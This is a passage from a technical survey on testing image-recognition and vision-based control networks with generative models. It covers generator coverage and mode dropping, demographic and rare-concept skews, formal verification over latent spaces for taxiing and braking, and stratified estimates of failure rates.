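If the sample does contain one such frame, the score may count it as covered anyway. With k = 5, the ball around that frame extends to its fifth-nearest neighbour. All of its neighbours are ordinary frames, so the ball is likely to be large and to contain ordinary generated images, just as the ball around 12 contained every generated point in the example. For a ball to contain only dangerous frames, the sample would need at least six of them, which takes 600,000 frames on average.

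The feature network adds to the difficulty because, if it was trained on ordinary photographs, it may give nearly the same features to a frame with a tyre on the road and the same frame without the tyre. *Rarity Score* (2022) also points out that precision and recall are designed for sets of images and are hard to apply to a single one, so a good average doesn't guarantee that any particular test is good.

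The scores are still useful for rejecting a generator. If generator coverage on recent frames from the vehicle is far below its expected ceiling, the developers have a reason not to rely on passes until they know why coverage is low. They can also check whether a retrained generator has become worse by comparing scores computed with the same frames, feature network, k and sample sizes.

For a known hazard, the developers can collect frames that show it and examine them separately. They should first confirm that the feature network separates frames with the hazard from similar frames without it, then have people compare each frame with the closest generated images. If people found a good match for each of 200 independently collected frames, the developers could say with 95% confidence that the generator misses fewer than about 1.5% of frames of that kind. An overall coverage of 0.95 would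 not justify such a claim about any one hazard.

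## What generators leave out, and how test classes inherit it

A low recall score can show that a generator misses part of the real data, but not which part. To find out, researchers compare counts of objects, faces or visual features in generated and real images. Mode dropping means that a generator almost never produces some kind of content found in its training data.

### Objects missing from GAN scenes

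Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, used a network that assigns every pixel to one of 336 object classes. They ran it on 10,000 generated and 10,000 real scenes and compared the area each class occupied. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. For bedrooms, the mismatch (computed like the FID, but from object areas) was 428.4 for an early GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Even StyleGAN produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

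They then took real photographs containing people and searched for the closest image that the later layers of the generator could produce. Those layers can produce everything the whole generator can, so anything they can't produce, the whole generator can't either. Large human figures disappeared rather than coming out distorted, and the rest of the scene looked normal. A poor search could also make figures disappear, but this one recovered the GAN's own images almost perfectly.

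*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) gives two reasons why training tolerates such gaps. The discriminator may be too small to notice them, and GAN training may resemble minimising the KL divergence in the direction that hardly penalises omissions. If a generator leaves out a group that makes up 5% of the data and reproduces everything else perfectly, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{generator}\,\|\,\text{data})=\ln\frac{1}{0.95}\approx 0.05,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{generator})=\infty$$

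VAE training approximates the second direction, and Dola and colleagues write that modern VAEs do not suffer from mode collapse. That is plausible for whole kinds of image but less so for small objects. With a Gaussian decoder, the VAE's training loss penalizes omissions by squared pixel error, and a pedestrian who covers 200 pixels of a 512 by 512 frame takes up less than 0.1% of it. Blurring the pedestrian into the road therefore adds very little to the loss.

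Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox to estimate how many different images a GAN can make. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday. Similarly, if a batch of s images often contains a near-duplicate, the generator can probably make only about s² distinct images. One face GAN produced duplicates in half of all batches of about 400 images, which suggests it could make around 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than its training set contained. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 with class labels had to generate 500 ships before a duplicate was likely, but only 50 cars.

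Duplicates in a sample of fifty generated cars suggest that the generator produces about 2,500 distinct ones. A covering array of 14,658 tests would then contain each car about six times on average, even though latent coverage would still be 100%. The duplicate check can mislead, because a single image with a 10% probability would soon repeat however varied the rest were. It was also inconclusive for VAEs, whose faces were too blurry to compare.

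### Demographic skew

These early GANs also underrepresented some groups of people. *Imperfect ImaGANation* (2020) reports that non-white faces made up 24% of a training set but 1.33% of one GAN's output and 11.33% of another's.

Later GANs did better when sampled without truncation. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) found that StyleGAN2-ADA kept the racial proportions of its training data. Annotators labelled 4% of faces in a popular training set as Black, and the same share of faces generated without truncation. With truncation set to ψ = 0.5, the share fell to 0%. Truncation pulls every face towards the average of the training set, so it increased the share of Black faces when they formed 80% of the training data. The annotators also found truncated faces more convincing, so a tester who tunes truncation for realism may remove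 a minority without noticing.

Text-to-image models learn from far more data, but their pictures are also skewed. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, prompted four generations of Stable Diffusion for pictures of 20 occupations, without mentioning gender. On average, women's share of the pictures was lower than their share of the US workforce by 27 percentage points in version 1.5, 31 in SDXL and 20 in version 3 Medium. Women hold 48% of science jobs in the workforce data but appeared in 1–18% of the pictures of scientists. The category is broad, and only about 20% of physicists are women, so the true gap depends on which kind of scientist the prompt suggests. In a small trial on five occupations, GPT-image-1 drew 68.5% men, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models.

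*BAFIS* (2026) compared newer models with German employment figures and found that they did not exaggerate gender differences, although every model favoured white skin. The size of a skew therefore depends on the reference population. For a tester, that population should be the people who will pass in front of the deployed camera.

Some skews are in properties few testers would think to check, such as attractiveness. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) audited 27 generators, including GPT Image 2 and Midjourney v8, with prompts that never mentioned looks. For all 23 generators with enough ratings, people rated the generated faces as more attractive than photographed faces, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale. From Midjourney v6 to v8, the gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations in automatic scores but grew from 0.97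 to 1.62 points in human ratings, so an audit that relied on automatic scores would have reported an improvement that people did not see.

### Rare content and strong guidance

*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) is the largest audit by number of concepts. They had four diffusion models generate images from the captions of 10,000 photographs, then measured how strongly 32,000 visual concepts appeared in the real and generated versions. The models suppressed concepts, such as bird feeders and DVDs, more than they exaggerated them, and rare concepts generally fared worst. All four models failed to draw the plain white areas of documents, even when the caption specified them. The audit can miss any concept that its feature network represents badly.

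Those four models are now old, but newer ones share the weakness to some degree. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX-schnell still have difficulty generating unusual attributes, such as a smiling rose, and attributes this to the ordinary images that dominate their training. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) found surprisingly little variety when they gave SDXL-Turbo or FLUX-schnell the same prompt repeatedly. They recovered much of the missing variety by optimising the starting noise, so the models could produce at least some of it.

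Newer generators have made progress on variety. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) had people compare the variety of image sets from five models, and the newer Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 did best. The wording of the question strongly affected people's accuracy. In a pilot with sets of four images, they identified the more varied set 82.5% of the time when the question named a property, such as the colour of apples, but only 30% when it asked about variety in general.

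Part of the loss comes from a setting that the tester controls. Classifier-free guidance makes a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely. At each step the program computes the direction in which to change the noisy image without the prompt, s(x), and with it, s(x|y), then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat s=(1-\omega)\,s(x)+\omega\,s(x\mid y)$$

At a guidance strength of ω = 1, the model follows the prompt normally. Gupta and Brown used 7.5. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, explain why high values suppress rare content. Suppose street scenes lie on a line, with daylight at +1 for 95% of them and night at −1 for the other 5%. Their average is 0.9. While the image is still mostly noise, guidance pulls it towards ω times that average, or 4.5 for ω = 5, far on the daylight side. Night scenes remain possible, but by the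 time day and night scenes separate, few images are close enough to the night side to become night scenes. In the last steps, guidance also makes the daylight scenes more alike.

The evidence for this is clearer in Jin and colleagues' example pictures than in their scores. With ten denoising steps, their diversity score did not fall as ω rose, measuring 1.07 at ω = 3 and 1.08 at ω = 9. However, *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that raising ω from 3.5 to 7.5 lowered recall and another measure of variety for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Jin and colleagues suggest weak guidance at the start and end and strong guidance in between. At ω = 9, this schedule raised diversity from 1.08 to 1.22 with ten steps, but only from 1.20 to 1.23 with twenty.

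### From a missing group to a missing test class

Cells of equal prior probability pass these skews on to the tests. If a group forms 5% of real inputs but 1% of generated ones, the codes that decode to it have 1% of the prior probability. A method that spreads its tests evenly over the prior therefore gives the group about 1% of them. In the CIT4DNN array of 14,658 tests for digits, that is about 147 tests instead of 733.

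The coverage guarantee also weakens. If the group had its full 5% and lay exactly in the outermost of the 20 intervals of one latent dimension, three-way coverage would ensure that it appeared with all 28 × 400 = 11,200 pairs of intervals from the other eight dimensions. At 1%, the group fills only a fifth of that interval, and ordinary images fill the rest. Each of the 147 tests contains 28 pairs, so the group can appear with at most 4,116 of the 11,200 pairs, or 37%. The coverage score is 100% in both cases, because an ordinary image from the same interval counts equally toward it.

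If the generator can't produce the group at all, no code decodes to it, so the group has no cell. More tests, finer intervals or a larger t would make the coverage requirement stricter but wouldn't add any images of the group.

### How missing content counts as covered

The problem remains when the tests are real photographs if an encoder sorts them into cells. As Dola and colleagues point out, a VAE's encoder computes a code for any input, even one unlike the training data. A photograph of a fallen tree on a road therefore gets a code even if the training data contained no fallen trees. If the encoder responds only to features it learned, such as the bend in the road and the light, the photograph lands in the cell for an ordinary road with that bend and light.

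The reconstructions by Bau and colleagues show the same loss in a GAN. The search started from an encoder's code for a photograph of a church with a person in front and produced an image of the church without the person. A tester who used that image to classify the photograph would have marked a church with no person in front as covered.

This also affects which tests are kept. A selection program that keeps a photograph only when it reaches a new cell, as in the experiments by Byun and colleagues, will discard a photograph of a fallen tree whenever a photograph of an empty road already occupies its cell. A hundred photographs of fallen trees might add nothing to the score.

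An out-of-distribution filter partly fixes this by keeping meaningless images from raising coverage, but it can also remove the most useful tests. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* notes that a low density implies that the tested network had too few training samples in that region. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 road photographs show snow, which the training data lacked. If the filter rejects all 200 and the other 9,800 reach every combination, the coverage score is 100% and doesn't show that the snow images were removed. Testers should report how many images the filter rejected and have people separate the meaningless ones from valid but unfamiliar scenes.

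The filter can also accept images containing things the generator leaves out. In the 2021 study, it accepted 1.4% of clothing images as handwritten digits and 6.2% of CIFAR-10 photographs as house numbers. A road that is ordinary except for one small object is harder to catch than these. According to the study, a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can also give house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. The filter may therefore reject and hide an image of a snowy road, but accept the one with the fallen tree and count it as an empty road.

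### Blind spots shared with the tested network

Input Distribution Coverage trains both the VAE and the filter on the same data as the tested network, so the tests lack scenes that the network never learned, such as trams if no training image shows one. Mode dropping is less dangerous in this respect, because the dropped content was still in the training data and the network may have learned it.

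Training the generator and the classifier on separate data doesn't help with gaps that both datasets share. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, trained a generator of chest scans on different patients from those used to train the classifier, so the generator couldn't reproduce the classifier's training scans. But both groups of patients came from the same collection, with the same mix of sex, age and diagnosis, so any kind of scan missing from the collection would be missing from both.

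A generator trained on billions of web images can produce trams and snow that a developer never photographed, though it also has the skews described above. Fine-tuning it on the developer's own images, as Mozumder and colleagues did with simulated driving scenes, makes its output look more like the developer's camera images but may also bring back the gaps in them.

Using two unrelated generators may catch some omissions. Across the 32,000 concepts, Bohacek and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the blind spots of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but only 0.41 and 0.46 between Stable Diffusion and two other model families. All four were trained on the same web collection, so training data alone do not determine what a model omits. One model left out pans that the other three drew correctly. None of the four could draw the white documents, so no combination of them would have revealed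 that omission.

### What testers can do about it

If the group is rare but present, the tester can generate five times as many images of it, which restores the 733 tests in the example. This requires people or a classifier to recognise the group. Multiplying the weight of the existing 147 results by five takes less work, but the estimate is still no more reliable than one from 147 tests. Neither approach helps when there are no images of the group.

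Changes to the generator can go further. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) reviews evidence that reweighting the training data or modifying the sampler reduces the neglect of rare regions. But Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, object that such samplers target images that are rare under the generator's own distribution. These may include a dog on a white background, which is common in the world, unlike a stealth aircraft. They instead guide the sampler with a second, more broadly trained model. A tester can therefore learn what is rare on the road from a generator's rarest images only if the generator's distribution matches the road's.

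Targeted data collection addresses gaps that someone has already identified. *M4World* (2026) describes a driving-video generator trained on regular traffic. Its developers adapted it to trucks hauling trees using only a few real clips. Adding the resulting synthetic clips to an object detector's training data improved its recall on these trucks and left its performance on regular scenes about the same. This result concerns training rather than testing, but the detector probably would not have improved on real trucks unless the synthetic ones resembled them at least somewhat.

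Testers also need a list of required conditions that does not come from the generator. *Cosmos 3* (2026) notes that real driving video contains too much uneventful cruising. It therefore lists rare situations, such as emergency vehicles, cut-ins and pedestrians on unusual paths, and simulates them at different times of day, in different visibility and on different road surfaces. The list determines which situations appear, however rare they are in recorded traffic.

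Ibrahim and colleagues tested how well a listed class works for measurement. They gave their generator the sex, age group and diagnosis for each scan, then compared a classifier's results on the generated scans with its results on 71,037 real ones. The demographic groups ranked in the same order on both sets. The generated scans also gave better estimates of the classifier's performance on rare groups than a smaller real test set of 16,761 scans did, but the smaller real set was better for common groups.

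The comparison somewhat favours the generator, which had been trained on many of the patients it was supposed to stand in for. At least 65% of the 71,037 scans came from its training set. The generator also followed the list unevenly. A separate classifier recognised the requested sex in about 85% of generated scans but the requested age group in only 33–37%, compared with 20% for guessing among the five groups. The low figure for age may be because age is hard to read from a scan, but a tester still can't assume that the class labelled "over 80" contains scans typical of that age.

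A test report can therefore state, for each required condition, how many real images and how many generated images people accepted as showing it. The report would then show a zero for snow, even when latent coverage was 100%. The scenes that the out-of-distribution filter rejects are a good source of further conditions, because they include things that were missing from the generator's training data and that the people who wrote the list did not anticipate.

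## Formal verification over regions of a generator's latent space

Each test checks the network on the output decoded from one latent code, but a latent cell contains infinitely many codes. Formal verification aims to prove that the network behaves correctly for every code in a region. Verification tools can do this for networks with few inputs by taking a range for each input and computing bounds on the output.

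An image network has too many inputs for formal verification, and nobody can write down the pixel ranges that make up a runway. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso et al., 2021) avoids both problems by feeding the generator's output straight into the tested network. This forms a single network whose only inputs are the generator's few inputs.

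Suppose a generator has one latent input z between 0 and 1 and makes two pixels, with values z and 1 − z. The tested network adds them, so its output is always 1. A simple verifier bounds each pixel separately between 0 and 1, so it can only bound the output between 0 and 2. This is too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.6. If the verifier splits the range of z in half, one pixel lies between 0 and 0.5 and the other between 0.5 and 1. The output then can't exceed 1.5 in either half, which completes the proof.

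Practical verifiers compute tighter limits but also rely on splitting. If they run out of time, the result is inconclusive, which doesn't mean that the network fails.

### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

Katz and colleagues verified a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing. The network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ, and a fixed rule turns these estimates into a steering angle φ. They trained the generator on 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, each reduced to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels.

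The generator takes p, θ and two latent inputs meant to capture differences along the runway, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Katz and colleagues first trained a convolutional GAN, then trained a simpler network to imitate it, because most verifiers accept only simple layers.

They divided positions from −11 to 11 metres and headings from −30 to 30 degrees into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. They did not divide the latent inputs, so each cell includes their whole range. For every cell, the verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles that the joined network could produce. The equations of motion then give the possible next states:

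$$p\leftarrow p+v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi$$

Here v is the speed (5 metres per second), L is the distance between the front and back wheels (5 metres) and Δt is the time step. The program puts a box around all the possible next states and marks every cell the box touches as reachable. It then repeats the calculation from those cells.

The first property was that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centre line. Katz and colleagues proved this for every starting position on the runway, if the heading error was reasonably small. The result was inconclusive for cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards. In many of these cells, the aircraft probably does leave the runway. For example, an aircraft 9 metres from the centre line and pointing 30 degrees outwards moves sideways at 2.5 metres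 per second, so it crosses the edge in less than half a second.

The second property was that the network guides the aircraft towards the centre. From any starting position on the runway, with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the set of reachable cells shrank to a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and then stopped changing, so the aircraft stays in that region.

### Which images the runway proof covers

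Both proofs cover only images that the generator can make, and Katz and colleagues had to exclude some of those. Their first verification results showed that codes near the edge of the latent space often produced images with artifacts, so they narrowed the range of both latent inputs from ±1 to ±0.8, which leaves 36% of the latent square outside the proof. The cut seems reasonable, since it hardly changed their measure of how well the generator matched the training images. But a tester can always obtain a proof by removing enough of the codes that prevent it.

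They also trained and rejected a second simplified generator, which suffered from mode collapse and seemed to draw only the stretches between the dashes of the centre line. A proof using that generator would have been valid, and probably easier, because the property would have had to hold for fewer images. Leaving more out of a generator makes a proof easier but also less useful, because the proof does not cover what is missing.

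To check for such gaps, Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image oᵢ, taken in state sᵢ, was from the nearest image that the generator G could make for that state:

$$d_i=\min_z\,\|o_i-G(z,s_i)\|$$

Their recall is the share of training images for which this distance is below a chosen limit. The verifier searches all codes for the minimum distance, so this recall, unlike the usual recall scores, doesn't depend on a sample of generated images. A distance of 1 could mean that one pixel has changed from black to white, or that all 128 pixels are off by about 9% of the black-to-white range.

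The measure has two weaknesses. It uses the training images, and new images may be farther from anything the generator makes. Small distances can also hide important errors. The worst match for the chosen generator had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle, which changes few pixels but could affect the network's heading estimate.

Even perfect recall would leave a second gap, because the generator was trained on images from a flight simulator rather than a camera. All the images came from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. If glare on a wet runway causes the real network to err, the proof is still valid but doesn't cover that image.

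### Proofs along a line between two codes

Proofs about classifiers concern the classifier's output rather than a vehicle's path. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) encoded a photograph of a face and its mirror image, then studied the straight line between the two codes. Decoding points along this line makes the head appear to turn. They wanted to prove that a detector of 40 attributes, such as baldness, gives the same answers for every image decoded from the line.

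Many verifiers fail on a line between two latent points because they enclose the images it generates in a convex shape. Any convex shape that contains both end images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, a meaningless double exposure. ApproxLine, a tool built by Mirman and colleagues, instead follows the line through the network. Each layer bends the line into a chain of shorter straight pieces. ApproxLine tracks these pieces exactly until there are too many, then encloses groups of small neighbouring pieces in boxes. Mirman and colleagues used it on a decoder and detector with almost 99,000 neurons in total.

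ApproxLine proved that at least 32 of the 40 answers stayed correct as the head turned, and that 30 stayed the same along the line that added a moustache. It can also calculate how much of a line keeps the original answer. For "no beard", the share was between 83.522% and 83.528% as the moustache appeared. Random sampling would need more than two billion images to produce an interval that narrow with 99.99% confidence. A changed answer doesn't show which network is at fault, because the decoder may really have added a beard.

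A random latent code also has zero probability of falling on a given line, so a proof along the line doesn't extend to the cell around it. Images near the middle of a straight path may also be unrealistic. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) reports warped shapes and ambiguous classes there for StyleGAN2. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) instead uses directions that each change one property continuously, but notes that generators rarely provide these without further work.

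A tester could try to verify a whole latent cell in the same way. The outermost intervals of a Gaussian prior extend to infinity, so the tester would first have to set a finite limit on them. The proof should fail for any cell that contains more than one class, such as 4s and 9s, because a correct classifier can't give the same answer throughout the cell.

### From taxiing to emergency braking

The method of Katz and colleagues loses precision in two ways. It combines every steering angle possible in a cell with every state in that cell, although each state allows only some of those angles. It also rounds the result up to whole cells after every step. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) tracked which angles go with which states and joined several control steps into one large network to round less often. For the taxiing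 aircraft, this reduced the final set of reachable cells from 661 to 240. Joining two steps took 3,955 hours of computing, compared with 51 hours for one step at a time.

They then studied a car braking for a stationary obstacle, using images of 32 by 32 pixels and 10,000 cells of distance and speed. When they analysed one step at a time, they couldn't prove any cell safe, even for an almost stationary car 60 metres away. In one step of 0.05 seconds, such a car moves at most 1.5 centimetres. This may take it just over the border of its cell, and the method must then assume that it could be anywhere in the next cell, which is 60 centimetres long. Over many steps these overestimates add up, until the method can't rule out that the car reaches the obstacle.

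More frequent control makes this worse, although it usually improves the driving. With three steps joined, 38.7% of cells were inconclusive at 20 control steps per second, but only 3.5% at five. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) studies the extreme case, in which the taxiing aircraft steers continuously. It replaces the network in each cell with a linear rule plus an error margin wide enough to contain the network's true output.

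Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled every cell of the grey-image braking problem. They searched for crashes by simulation, then computed forward from the remaining cells and backward from the collision. They also began a version with colour images:

| Study | Images and latent inputs | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided | GPU-hours |
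|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Grey, four noise inputs within ±0.01 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Same generator | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Colour, height of the sun from 0° to 90° | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the crashes are unavoidable. Full braking in this model decelerates the car at 7.93 m/s², so a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 57 metres to stop. For about 32% of the combinations of distance and speed, no controller could avoid the obstacle.

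The grey-image results cover very little visual variety. The generator was designed with a standard Gaussian prior over its four latent inputs, but both studies restricted verification to values within 0.01 of zero. That box contains about four billionths of the prior's probability, so the proof covers little more than one image for each distance.

For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues trained a new generator whose only latent input is the height of the sun. A proof then covers every height from the horizon to directly overhead, and a developer can judge whether the car will encounter other conditions. The new generator's images matched held-out simulator frames with a structural similarity of 0.82 (1 means identical), compared with 0.49 for an earlier colour GAN. The comparison favours the new generator because it received the true height of the sun for each frame.

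They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. They had also replaced the original attention-based network, which estimates distance, with a smaller convolutional one. In a trial that gave each network about ten GPU-hours, they proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and only 10 with the original. The original's distance estimates, however, were more than twice as accurate. A developer may therefore have to choose between the more accurate network and the one that is easier to verify.

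Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed latent inputs, so their generator makes exactly one image for each state. They argue that noise inputs have no physical meaning and force the verifier to consider images that no camera would produce. Without these inputs, the computed safety margins were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. The objection is fair for noise, but a generator with one image per state can't show the same road at both noon and dusk. A latent input with a physical meaning seems better for an outdoor camera.

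### Connecting a proof to real images

For a proof to cover the real camera, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) assume in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* that every real image, in every state and under all conditions, lies within a distance ε of some image the generator can make for that state. Under this assumption, a controller that is safe for all images within ε of a generated one is also safe for the real images.

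They apply the verifier to a random sample of N starting states instead of all of them. If it proves a share V/N of these safe, then with confidence 1 − δ the share of all starting states that are safe is at least

$$\frac{V}{N}-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

They used 2,000 starting states. At 95% confidence, the subtracted term is 3 percentage points, so 1,900 successful proofs would show that at least 92% of starts are safe.

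This sampling doesn't test the assumption about images, and Ma and colleagues report no measured value of ε. No finite set of photographs could establish the assumption, because an image taken under new conditions may be farther from the generator's outputs than any photograph in the set. A large ε would make the assumption more plausible, but the verifier would then have to cover so many distorted images that the proof might fail. Their experiments included a tenth-scale car in a model city, with a generator fine-tuned on 400 hand-labelled photographs from the car's surroundings.

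Other researchers don't use a generator. They record the perception system's error when the true state is known, calculate a statistical limit on that error, and prove safety for every error within the limit. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) surveys one way to calculate the limit. For example, given 99 recorded errors, a new error from the same conditions has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest.

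*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets separate limits for different regions of the state space because perception accuracy varies between them. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) estimates how often a system detects an object in each group of states. Being 95% confident about 100 groups together requires 99.95% confidence for each. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) also checks whether a guarantee from one environment holds in the environment where the system will operate. These methods make a statistical claim about recorded conditions instead of a claim about every generated image.

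### What proof adds to sampling

For the braking problem, Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations from each of 10,000 cells and found crashes in 3,463 cells. Akinwande and colleagues found one more such cell and proved all the others safe, so simulation alone had sorted all but one cell correctly.

If none of 5,000 runs for a single cell ends in a crash, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.06% of such runs would crash. A proof lowers that bound to zero, apart from possible rounding errors in the verifier's arithmetic, which Akinwande and colleagues do not rule out. The difference matters most when failures occupy a region so small that random sampling would probably miss it.

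Proof and sampling depend equally on the generator, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that their generator matches the camera it replaces. Suppose that 1% of real drives include snow, which the generator can't produce. The proof removes an uncertainty of up to 0.06% about the drives that the generator can represent, but the network's behaviour in the snowy 1% remains unknown.

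## Estimating failure probabilities cell by cell

When a network is too large to verify, a tester can still estimate how often it fails. If every input belongs to exactly one of m cells, the overall failure rate is

$$\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\lambda_i$$

where wᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the failure rate inside that cell. The t-way combinations of a covering array can't serve as cells here, because each test belongs to many of them at once. Four latent dimensions with ten intervals each would do, and give 10,000 cells. For now, suppose that people have removed the label errors and that real images fail as often as generated ones from the same cell.

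A tester who runs nᵢ random tests in cell i and sees fᵢ failures can use the stratified estimator:

$$\hat\lambda=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{f_i}{n_i},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\lambda)=\sum_i w_i^2\,\frac{\lambda_i(1-\lambda_i)}{n_i}$$

For a fixed total number of tests, the variance is smallest when nᵢ is proportional to wᵢ√(λᵢ(1 − λᵢ)). Cells therefore deserve more tests if they are common or if their results are hard to predict. Take two cells, one with 90% of the inputs and a failure rate of 0.1%, the other with 10% of the inputs and a failure rate of 10%. The overall rate is 1.09%, and 1,000 tests estimate it with these standard errors:

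| Allocation | Tests in the common cell | Tests in the rare cell | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | about 900 | about 100 | 0.33 points |
| Proportional to weight | 900 | 100 | 0.31 points |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 0.18 points |
| Best | 487 | 513 | 0.18 points |

Random sampling would need about 3,200 tests to match the best allocation. But the best allocation depends on the failure rates, which the tester doesn't know. A small pilot run can give rough estimates, but a cell with no failures in the pilot would then get no further tests, so every cell needs a minimum number of tests.

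### Thirty passes in each of 10,000 cells

Suppose the 10,000 cells are equally likely in use, and the network passes 30 random tests in each. If its overall failure rate were λ, the chance of passing all 300,000 tests would be at most (1 − λ)^300,000. This drops below 5% once λ exceeds about 3/300,000, so the tester can be 95% confident that the network fails on fewer than 1 input in 100,000.

The result for any one cell is much weaker, because only 30 of the tests were in that cell. Solving (1 − λᵢ)^30 = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 9.5% on λᵢ. If each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, up to 500 of the 10,000 could be wrong on average. To be 95% confident in all of them together, the tester needs 99.9995% confidence in each, which raises the bound to 33%.

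| Tests per cell, all passed | Overall failure rate below | Rate in one chosen cell below | Rate in every cell below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3,300 | 95% | 99.9995% |
| 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 33% |
| 300 | 1 in a million | 1% | 4% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 0.4% |

"Every class passed" is therefore a weak statement. A coverage score of 100% requires only one test per class, as in the top row. Even with 30 tests per cell, the overall bound allows one cell to have a failure rate of 10% if the network never fails elsewhere. A network that missed one in ten pedestrians at dusk, for example, would still pass all 30 tests in that cell about 4% of the time.

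Showing that every cell has a failure rate below 1% would take about 1,200 failure-free tests per cell, or 12 million in all. Larger cells would require fewer tests in total. With only 100 cells, the original 300,000 tests would show that every cell's failure rate is below 0.25%, if none failed. However, each rate would be an average over more varied images, so it could be low even if the network failed often in a small part of the cell.

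### Small cells weighted by use

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) turned the weighted sum into a full assessment method. They estimate the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong, which they call the probability of misclassification per input. They take their weights from the operational profile instead of from a generator's prior.

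They demonstrate the method on points in a square, which the classifier sorts into classes. First they measure how close two points with different labels can be, and choose cells smaller than that, so that each cell should contain only one true label. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. To estimate the cells' weights, they place a smooth bump on every recorded point, add up the bumps, and take the height of the total at the centre of each cell. Then they draw random points inside each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.

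The weights and failure rates are both estimates, so Zhao and colleagues combine their uncertainties. If the estimates are independent, with means wᵢ and λᵢ, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\lambda)=\sum_i\Big(\lambda_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_i)+w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\lambda_i)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\lambda_i)\Big)$$

For 97.5% confidence, the upper bound is the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. The published bounds don't seem to follow this rule. In the main example, the estimate is 0.489% and the stated variance is 0.000004, which gives a bound of about 0.9%, but the published bound is 0.490%. Leaving out the square root gives the published figure, so either the bound is too low or the stated variances are actually standard deviations.

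| Data | Ordinary test error | Cells weighted equally | Cells weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

In the main example, weighting by use raises the estimate because the errors lie near the boundary between classes, where the data are dense.

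The estimates for points are also far below the test error, which is harder to explain. If the test points are a random sample from use, their error rate already estimates the same probability, yet for the sparse data the test error is 8% and the estimate is 0.83%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to networks that resist small disturbances. Another likely cause is how they label cells that contain no recorded point. They take the true label from a majority vote of the tested network's own answers, so a network that is wrong throughout such a cell is counted as making no errors there. This would explain why the gap is largest for sparse data, which leave more cells empty, and smallest for dense data.

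### From points to images

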